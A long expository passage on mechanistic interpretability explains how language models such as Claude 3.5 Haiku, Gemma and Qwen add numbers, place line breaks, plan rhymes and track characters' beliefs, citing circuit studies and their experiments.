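The study also partly fills the gap in the helix account. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In questions about hours, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add is 1 more than a multiple of 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, so this neuron works much like an entry in Haiku's lookup table. For hours, months and weekdays, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that responds to the first number and another that responds to the second. In plain addition, both readings respond to both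 numbers. GPT-J must combine the numbers differently, because its neurons don't multiply two readings.

Haiku's two routes resemble a coarse version of the clocks, with the last digit on the ten-hour clock and the size on the line and the larger circles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes Llama's parallel calculations as ambiguous on their own but enough to determine the answer together. The match is incomplete, though, because Ameisen and colleagues also found important features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which a few regular circles can't describe. The helix probably describes much of the circuit well, with some less regular rules alongside it.

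Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic number representations across many language models, but in models trained from scratch on addition, whether they form depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations a model learns depend on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts its weights. The open models in these experiments all treat small numbers as single tokens, whereas Gemma and Qwen models split them into digits and so need extra steps to put each number together.

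## Deciding when to break a line of text

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text must also predict where each line ends. The model receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model builds up an approximate character count, compares it with the line width, and checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

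One prompt has lines of 49 and 47 characters, followed by a third line that ends with "atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but the third line already has 42 characters, and a space plus the word would bring it to 51. Haiku predicts a line break instead, with a probability of 79%. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, and Haiku continues with the word.

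The limit in this passage is 50 characters, but Haiku has to infer that from the earlier lines. The word after the 49-character line is "the", which would have brought that line to 53, so the limit must be from 49 to 52. "Aluminum" would still fit if the limit were 51 or 52, so the break is likely but not certain. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

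The calculation for "aluminum" has these parts:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Characters used | 42 | From the first layers |
| Line width | About 50 | At the earlier line breaks |
| Characters left | About 8 | About a third of the way through the model |
| Length of the next word, with its space | 9 | Later layers |

### Counting with several heads

The initial vector for each token contains information about the token's length. In principle, a single attention head could add these lengths up. Suppose it gives 5% of its attention to each token since the last line break and the rest to the break itself. If it copies each token's length and nothing from the break, its output is 0.05 times the number of characters in the line, or 2.1 for 42 characters.

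This head's leftover attention goes to the line break, so later tokens don't dilute the signal from earlier ones the way they do in the bracket-counting circuit. But after 20 tokens, no attention is left over.

Haiku's heads are less exact and divide up the work. Near the start of a line, each head attends only to the last line break, and after some number of tokens it shifts its attention to the recent tokens. This number differs from head to head. One head in the first layer works roughly like this:

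| What the head attends to | Character counts its output favours |
|---|---|
| Only the line break, for about the first four tokens | 5–20 |
| Only recent tokens, of average length | About 40 |
| Only recent tokens, mostly short | 10–35 |
| Only recent tokens, mostly long | Above 40 |

The default of 40 corresponds to about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces. When the head splits its attention between the break and the recent tokens, it outputs a mixture of these estimates.

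This head alone gives a rough estimate, but other heads switch at different points and so cover other parts of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. With 11 heads from the first two layers, this rises to 0.97. The second-layer heads take the first layer's estimate as input and refine it. The researchers left the MLPs out of this analysis because the attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count.

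After two layers, a classifier trained to read the count from the residual stream still had a typical error of five characters, about the length of a short word. The representation became more precise over the next two layers.

### Why the count lies on a curve

The simplest way to store a character count would be along a single direction, with each extra character lengthening the vector. But with 150 counts, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest vectors would be very long. Normalisation makes this worse by removing much of the difference in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions.

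Haiku does something in between. The researchers averaged its vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like the helix that other models use for addition. The vectors move along the curve as the count rises, so neighbouring counts have similar vectors and those for counts further apart point in different directions.

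Ten features cover the curve. Each is active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three features are usually active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The features and the curve therefore describe the same thing. The researchers found the features first, after making little progress with probes and patching alone, but the curve makes the next step easier to understand.

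### Measuring the space that is left

The vector at each line break represents the width of the line it ends as a position on a similar curve. Attention heads called boundary heads then compare the current count with this width.

An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so it couldn't measure how close the character count is to the line width if both were plain numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give a product of 2,100, but a width of 100 gives 4,200, even though that line has far more space left. If the count and the width are instead represented as points on a curve, the head can rotate the count so that it lines up with a slightly larger width. The score is then high only when about the right number of characters is left, whatever the line width.

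In a simplified example, the numbers from 1 to 150 lie on a circle, 2.4 degrees apart. A count of 42 is at 100.8 degrees and a width of 50 is at 120 degrees. A head that rotates every count by 19.2 degrees, or eight places, makes the two coincide. The match between a rotated count and the width is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide.

One circle gives a very broad peak, so the table also shows the average match over three circles. On the second and third circles, each extra character turns the hand two and three times as far:

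| Characters left | Match on one circle | Average match on three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 38 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 58 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

With three circles, which take up six dimensions, the head can distinguish 8 from 18 much more clearly. In the last row, the match falls and then partly recovers, a side effect of fitting so many counts into so few dimensions. Haiku's count has the same ripples. They do little harm because the softmax gives most of the attention to the highest scores. Circles like these describe Haiku's curve fairly well, capturing at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

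Gurnee and colleagues found the rotation in the weights of the boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After they pass through a boundary head's query and key matrices, the best-matching pairs have a similarity close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

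A single boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left in the line, because its response peaks at one distance and falls off on both sides. For example, one head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku uses three heads in the same layer with different rotations, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. Other layers have similar sets of about three heads.

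The researchers didn't work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones, and these methods would give different results when the width changes partway through a document.

### Checking whether the next word fits

The boundary heads activate features that respond to the space left, regardless of which word comes next. Features later in the model combine this information with the predicted word. In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt, the most influential feature responds when the next word would make the line too long. Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line. The feature raises the logit of a line break and lowers the logit of "aluminum". Other features respond when the next word just fits, and make a break less likely.

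About 90% of the way through the model, the space left and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so they work like two coordinates on a graph. In the example, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4). A straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A later component therefore needs only a weighted sum:

length of the next word − characters left

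Subtracting the number of characters left on the line from the length of the next word gives 1 for "aluminum", which calls for a break, and −4 for "tin". If both quantities were added along the same direction, an 8-character word with 9 characters left would give the same total as a 9-character word with 8 left.

On real text, a boundary of this kind scored a point where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku sometimes predicts the wrong word. The account also leaves out words made of several tokens, for which the length of the whole word matters even though the model predicts only one token at a time.

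Haiku doesn't seem to check every possible next word in this way. If it did, the probability of all the words that are too long to fit would move to the line break, and the rest of its prediction would stay much the same. The researchers compared its predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and found that they were quite different.

The unused space at the end of a line also helps predict the first word of the next line. If a line ended eight characters short of the limit, the next word probably has at least eight letters, since a shorter one would have fitted. Haiku has features for this too.

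### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers changed its position on it. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count c:

x′ = x − μ(42) + μ(c)

The researchers edited the representations in three early layers at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku predicted a break, and so did editing the two dimensions for the space left. When they removed either set of dimensions on ordinary wrapped text, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Because the prompt stayed the same throughout, these results are strong evidence that the circuit uses these representations.

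*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a test that fitted a helix, a simplified version of the curve, to the count at layer 5 and then removed it. This had little effect within the main range of line widths, but errors grew as lines became wider. The model in that test probably also uses parts of the count that the helix doesn't describe.

### Strings that mislead the count

The researchers also looked for text that would confuse the circuit, so they examined what the counting heads do elsewhere. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but sometimes attend to "@@" instead. This string is a marker in git diffs, which list changes to code. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the line break.

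When "@@" was inserted into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended partly to it and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break. The string also caused Haiku to answer incorrectly when asked which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the choices.

The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction much more, including ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of these are used in code or to separate parts of a text. Pairs that got more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. As with the bracket circuit's errors on long lists, the researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to find a failure that would be hard to guess from the task alone.

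### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same representation in models whose weights are public, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The ability to predict breaks depends on more than size. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of them correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9%. Differences in training data, such as the amount of wrapped text, are a likely reason.

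In most of the models, the average vectors for different positions in the line also formed a smooth curve, and three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation. GPT-2's curve was less regular. The position was easiest to read in layers 3 to 6 in five of the seven models, and in layers 11 and 18 in the other two, which is later than in Haiku.

These results show that the information is present, but T-Tech didn't test whether the models use it. Every line had the same limit, so the number of characters left was always 150 minus the number used. The curve could therefore represent either quantity, or both. This might explain part of the difference in layers, since Haiku computes the count first and then the space left.

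### Stating the count and using it

A model can also state how many characters a line has, but this seems to use a different representation of the count. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens, which reads from the middle layers the words a model is disposed to produce. The researchers gave the model the same wrapped passage with three different tasks. They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, along the directions that the J-lens assigns to those numbers:

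| Task | Numbers visible in the J-lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | Line breaks in the same place |
| State the character count | At 20 token positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The stated count changed to almost exactly the number expected from the swap, and the first letter changed from "f" for "forty" to "s" for "sixty". Across 11 passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks didn't.

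The second column partly explains the first row, because swapping the numbers changes little if they are hardly active while the model continues the passage. The result means that the model can place line breaks without first putting the count into a form it can report. When a question requires the number, the model produces that form as well. The line breaks may still depend on the count, and in Haiku, editing the curve did change them.

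An instruction can have the same effect as a question. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line, the J-lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. These readings were less reliable than the model's placement of line breaks. In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of them matched the true width, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction.

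Both forms may come from the same early count, but the swap can't show this because it changes only the later, reportable form. A better test would move the early count along its curve and check whether the number the model states and the line break change together.

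## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku needs to predict only the next word to place a line break, but a rhyme can depend on a word several tokens further on. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas question in Haiku found evidence that it planned the second line, picking "rabbit" first and then writing towards it. They had expected it to improvise by choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end, when there might be no word that both rhymed and made sense.

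### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers drew an attribution graph for the word "rabbit". Features at the token "it" activate features for rhyming with sounds such as "it" and "eet". These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line.

Attention heads at every later token can read the features at the line break, so the model has to work out the candidate rhymes only once. At "starving", the information from the line break activates "say rabbit" features, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

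The candidates also affect words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the planned last word helps determine a word three places earlier.

These features are also active outside planning. For example, one for "green", which the researchers found in another poem, is active on the word "green" in all kinds of text. Such a feature is part of a plan when it is active before the word is due and the model uses it at later tokens.

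### Changing the candidate word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending.

In a second test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

Researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Claude 3.5 Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

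This shows that features at the line break can control a whole line, but not how often they normally do. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) also points out that the Haiku study doesn't report how strong its interventions were, so it's hard to tell how far they pushed the features beyond normal activity.

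*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result in a later Claude model, using the J-lens, which reads words from the middle layers. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, "coming fight" became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which shows that the model uses the planned word at least one word early. The test does not show that the model reads the plan from the line break, because the researchers made the swap at every token, including the one just before "coming".

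### A plan or a lasting association?

The "rabbit" features could have a simpler explanation. Carrots are associated with rabbits, and a head that attends from the line break to "it" would copy the sound of that word to the line break. The resulting trace of "rabbit" might persist and make the model more likely to end the line with that word, without shaping the rest of the line, or it might have no effect. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, warn that the line break may contain information about the rhyme only because it attends to the rhyming word, even if nothing later uses that information.

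*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). The paper gives "The capital of Texas is Austin" as a counterexample. A model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" with or without it, so the second condition isn't met.

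Reading a future word from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence of planning. A stronger test is to change the representation of that word and see whether the last word of the line changes. The most informative test is to see whether the earlier words also change in a way that makes the new ending more likely.

Haiku often passes the second test, and in a few examples the earlier words clearly suit the new ending. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note that this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in a model that outsiders can't examine. They and several other teams have run such tests on open models.

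### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over many first lines with each rhyme and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token:

v = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

In nearly all the models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. The researchers conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan. This result alone is weak evidence, though, because steering there is much like replacing the word that the next line must rhyme with, and a model that improvises would also produce the new rhyme.

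The line break is a better place to look for a rhyme chosen in advance, since it has no sound of its own. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui reached a similar result by activation patching in 14 models. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear". If the next line then ended in a word like "appear", those activations had determined the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched all layers at one token:

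| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which patching the line break had a clear effect. Size alone can't explain this, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. In the larger models of all three families, information about the coming rhyme could also be read at the line break, but in most of them patching it made almost no difference, as the objection predicts.

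In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of a line to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They changed only what these heads read from the last word, then inserted the heads' outputs at the line break of an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best single layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

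These results show that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break to pass on a rhyme, but it may pass on only the sound. In Haiku, the features at the line break represent particular words.

### Small models seem to improvise

Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) searched for features that promote a later word. Suppressing these features also had to remove that word, change the next word and change at least one word in between. They found no such features for this line. Features for "habit" mattered only at the very end, where cues from sound and meaning combined.

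Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Activating a rhyme word there strongly affected the start of the next line rather than the rhyme at its end. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected "around" but keeps the original rhyme.

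Jacopin had selected features that directly promote rhyming words, so the search could have missed a plan in another form. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the entire vector at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the corresponding vector from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two vectors were measurably different, so the line break contained information about the first line's ending, but that information had almost no influence on the rhyme. This is strong evidence against a plan at the line break in this model, though it could still take the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

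### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. Although nothing in the prompt now required a rhyme, all the models still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. When the researchers had steered the model towards another rhyme while it wrote the line, the earlier words made the new rhyme more likely to a similar degree.

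In Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning, where a model chooses earlier words to fit a planned rhyme. When they steered the features for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line toward a new rhyme, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time. But the wording the models wrote under steering was no more likely to lead to the new rhyme than their original wording, when the same steering was applied to both.

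A difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could take the rhyme from there, and a small contribution from the wording would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, which makes their test more sensitive, but it doesn't show how early in the line the wording begins to adapt.

Other evidence suggests that it often begins late. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma2 9B that attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break from every token of the second line. They usually affect the output only near the end. In one example, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". The difference between the logits of "sun" and "every" rose from −2.6 to 5.48. Changing only the two heads' outputs raised it to 4.61, so they accounted for

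(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. In the other three examples, they accounted for 59% to 93%.

The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen3 works similarly. The model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Partway through, features for the approaching end of a line cause heads to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also has features for a particular word shortly before it is due, such as a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

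### Planning one word ahead

Planning is easier to demonstrate over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Models of intermediate size fell in between.

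In the larger models, features for "accountant" are active before the model outputs "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and that multiplying them by five in cases the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, which could happen simply because the two words often occur together. When they held all other features fixed, changing the "accountant" features had much less effect. Most of their influence must therefore go through other features, including ones that promote "an".

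Short-range planning also seems to occur in code. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned and sometimes improvised on similar programming problems. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing an early feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule. The feature could represent a plan to write "1", but it might also represent the instruction to use the second element.

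Rhyme is still the most common test of planning over longer distances, partly because it is easy to detect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that rhyming sounds had their own groups of transcoder features, while cooking terms and types in code did not. Models might still plan in those areas, but this method couldn't locate the plan.

### Why a model would prepare a word early

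Training rewards a model for predicting each next token, so it isn't obvious why its activations at a line break should represent a word that comes much later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the training signal from an error on a later word passes back through attention and changes what the model computes at earlier tokens. In circuit sharing, a feature that is useful at one token also appears at others, because the model uses the same weights at every token. A "rabbit" feature that arose through circuit sharing would be a by-product of its usefulness at other tokens.

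Researchers can separate the two with myopic training, which blocks the training signal that travels back through attention from later tokens to earlier ones. Later tokens can still read earlier ones, but the model isn't trained to prepare information for later tokens. In a small experiment by Rofin and colleagues, myopic models couldn't learn a task that requires something like an induction circuit, where each token stores information about the preceding token that is useful only later.

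In ordinary language the effect seems smaller. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that most look-ahead, especially in smaller models, was better explained by features that already help with the next token, but that pre-caching became more important as models grew. Myopically training a model large enough to write good couplets would show whether candidate rhymes at the line break are also by-products of predicting the next token. Even if they are, they could help shape the line, because later heads can learn to use whatever information is present at the line break.

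## What the circuits have in common

The eight circuits range from two attention heads in a toy model to groups of features spread across Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the table, a step counts as separate only if it depends on the result of the previous step, and one step may take several layers.

| Behaviour | Model | Steps | Where the work happens | What attention moves | How the parts merge at the output |
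|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a pattern | Two-layer attention-only model | 2 | Token after the earlier copy; current token | The preceding token's identity, then the token to repeat | Induction heads raise the same logit |
| Closing a quotation mark | Sparse model trained on Python | 2 | Opening mark; last token | Which kind of mark it is | The sign of one channel decides |
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 small | 4 | "went"; second "John"; final "to" | Where "John" first appeared, then "Mary" | Name movers add, negative heads subtract |
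| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 3 | End of the subject; last token | An attribute that fits the relation | Several partial answers add up |
| Chaining two facts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | "Dallas"; "capital"; last token | The place, and the kind of answer wanted | Texas, "say a capital" and a shortcut add up |
| Adding two numbers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | "=" | Both numbers | Approximate size and last digit add up |
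| Breaking a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | Earlier line breaks; each token of the line | Token lengths and line widths | One feature raises the break and lowers the word |
| Choosing a rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | End of the first line; line break; end of the second line | The sound, then candidate words | "Say rabbit" features raise the logit |

### Doing the work early and moving the result

In most of these cases, the model computes a result at the first token where it has the information it needs, and attention heads carry that result to later tokens. GPT-2 small detects the repeated name at the second "John", the first token where the repetition can be detected. The Eiffel Tower's attributes appear at "Tower", where the name is complete. The sparse model classifies a quotation mark at the mark itself. The model needs to compute each result only once, however many later tokens use it.

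Addition is the clearest exception. In "36+59=", Haiku could combine the two numbers at "59", but it combines them at "=". Llama-3-8B also solved most two-number problems when researchers let it combine the numbers only at the last token. Waiting may be useful because more digits or another operation could follow "59". Most open models that write couplets also seem to wait until near the end of the second line to fetch the rhyming sound.

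### Sums, parallel routes and suppression

Several contributions usually add up at the last token. In fact recall, the Dallas question and addition, each contribution can be too vague to determine the answer alone. Summing suits a transformer because every component adds its output to the same running vector. The quotation-mark circuit is an exception because one head copies a single number, and the sign of that number determines the answer. The minimal induction circuit also needs only one head at the output.

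Most of the circuits have parallel routes, but these don't always serve the same purpose. Haiku's addition routes supply different parts of the answer, while its two routes from "Dallas" both favour the whole answer, "Austin". Parallel routes don't always provide a backup. In the name task, two groups of heads detect the same repetition, yet the isolated circuit does badly if either group is removed. The minimal induction circuit and the quotation-mark circuit each have a single route.

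Suppression is also common. GPT-2 small steers attention away from "John", and Haiku lowers the logit of a word that won't fit on the line. Some circuits combine suppression with a default. Haiku declines to answer questions about people unless "known entity" features suppress that response. The bracket circuit writes almost nothing unless the list is nested deeply enough to draw attention away from the sink. The two-head induction circuit, the quotation-mark circuit and the main account of the Dallas question include neither suppression nor defaults.

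Spare components are well documented only for names, where backup heads take over from the name movers, and for facts, which models can retrieve through several sets of layers. Other circuits may also have spare components, which methods for finding circuits can miss. Pruning a sparse model to its smallest circuit removes them by design, and an attribution graph shows only the features that were active on one prompt.

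### Following a pointer to a character's belief

Tracking who believes what in a story is quite different from the eight tasks, so it is a useful test of how general these features are. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* studies this mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what each character believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

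The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup at the token "coffee", where they serve as an address, along with coffee's own mark, "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the last token and act as a pointer. The pointer enters the query of an attention head, matches the address at "coffee", and brings back "second drink". This mark then acts as a new pointer, which retrieves the word "coffee". Each lookup is called a lookback.

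The researchers tested the second lookup by patching. They used a second story with new drinks and with the characters and objects in the opposite order, so the answer was the first drink, "tea". They copied the last token's vector from this run into the run on the original story. If the vector contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is not the right answer to either question.

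The model consistently answered "beer" when any layer from 34 to 52 was patched, and "tea" in all 80 test cases when layers after 56 were patched. The model must therefore follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56. The evidence for this is strong because "beer" is hard to explain without a pointer. Similar tests located the marks at the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the addresses at the drinks in layers 33 to 38.

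A further lookback seems to handle sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The researchers took a story in which Bob can't see Carla and patched in activations from one in which he can. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did, as one would expect if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. It is less certain what this lookup retrieves, because the stories have only two characters, which are too few to distinguish all the possibilities.

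An induction circuit works similarly to a lookback, using information about the preceding token as the address. But in an induction circuit the current token provides the query, whereas a lookback copies the same identifier both to the position that stores the information and to the position that needs it. In belief tracking, too, the model does work early and transfers the results later. Because the question comes after the story, the model stores information that would help with many possible questions.

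### When the pointer is blurred

"First" and "second" are easy to tell apart, but a model may need to find the eleventh item in a list of twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models then rely on other pointers as well. One of their examples is a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Tim. The researchers replaced the last token's vector with one from another list, where the question was about Ann, who came second and loved pie. The new answer depends on what the vector points to:

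| The vector points to | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two pointers mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional pointer indicated, so this pointer seems to be imprecise there. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A simple formula that combined all three pointers matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

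The direct pointer to a word exists partly because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", so a model asked "Who loves tea?" can't find "Tim" by matching "tea". It must first retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere later in the text. Retrieval from a list therefore has parallel routes whose effects add up, much like fact recall.

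### Stages by depth

The order of steps within a circuit may also reflect a broader division of labour between layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four stages:

| Stage | Main change | Evidence | Related circuit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining tokens | Nearby tokens combine into words and names | Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens | "Eiffel" and "Tower" become one building |
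| Building features | The vector gains meaning from context | Probes improve, but the next word is still unclear | The model adds facts about the tower |
| Forming predictions | Many neurons promote possible next words | These neurons appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way through | "Paris" gains support |
| Sharpening | Other neurons suppress unsuitable words and features | Suppressing neurons are most common in the last layers | Copy suppression lowers a repeated word |

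GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy when researchers deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. Swapping did less harm than deleting. But changing the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

This robustness can be compatible with circuits whose steps must happen in order, because dependent heads are often several layers apart and swapping two neighbouring layers can leave their order intact. The results are also averages over a million tokens of ordinary text, much of which may not require a long circuit. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that the model may process particular kinds of token differently.

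Later work gives more direct evidence of a change near the middle. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, recorded a model's activations while it judged whether a text was positive or negative, then inserted them while the same model answered a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D when the activations were inserted in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted in later layers. The model therefore seems to use its first half to establish which answers are possible and its second half to choose between them.

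Gupta and colleagues also report that early layers predict very common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, and later layers changed about 80% of these predictions. This evidence is weaker because the researchers read the predictions with a probe trained to match the model's final output, and such a probe might favour common words whenever a vector contains little information.

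In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows a similar division. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model, contain abstract concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and relate to the next token after that. To check the first boundary without the lens, researchers gave the model an artificial blend of two country names. In early layers, the vector at that token changed gradually as they adjusted the blend. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

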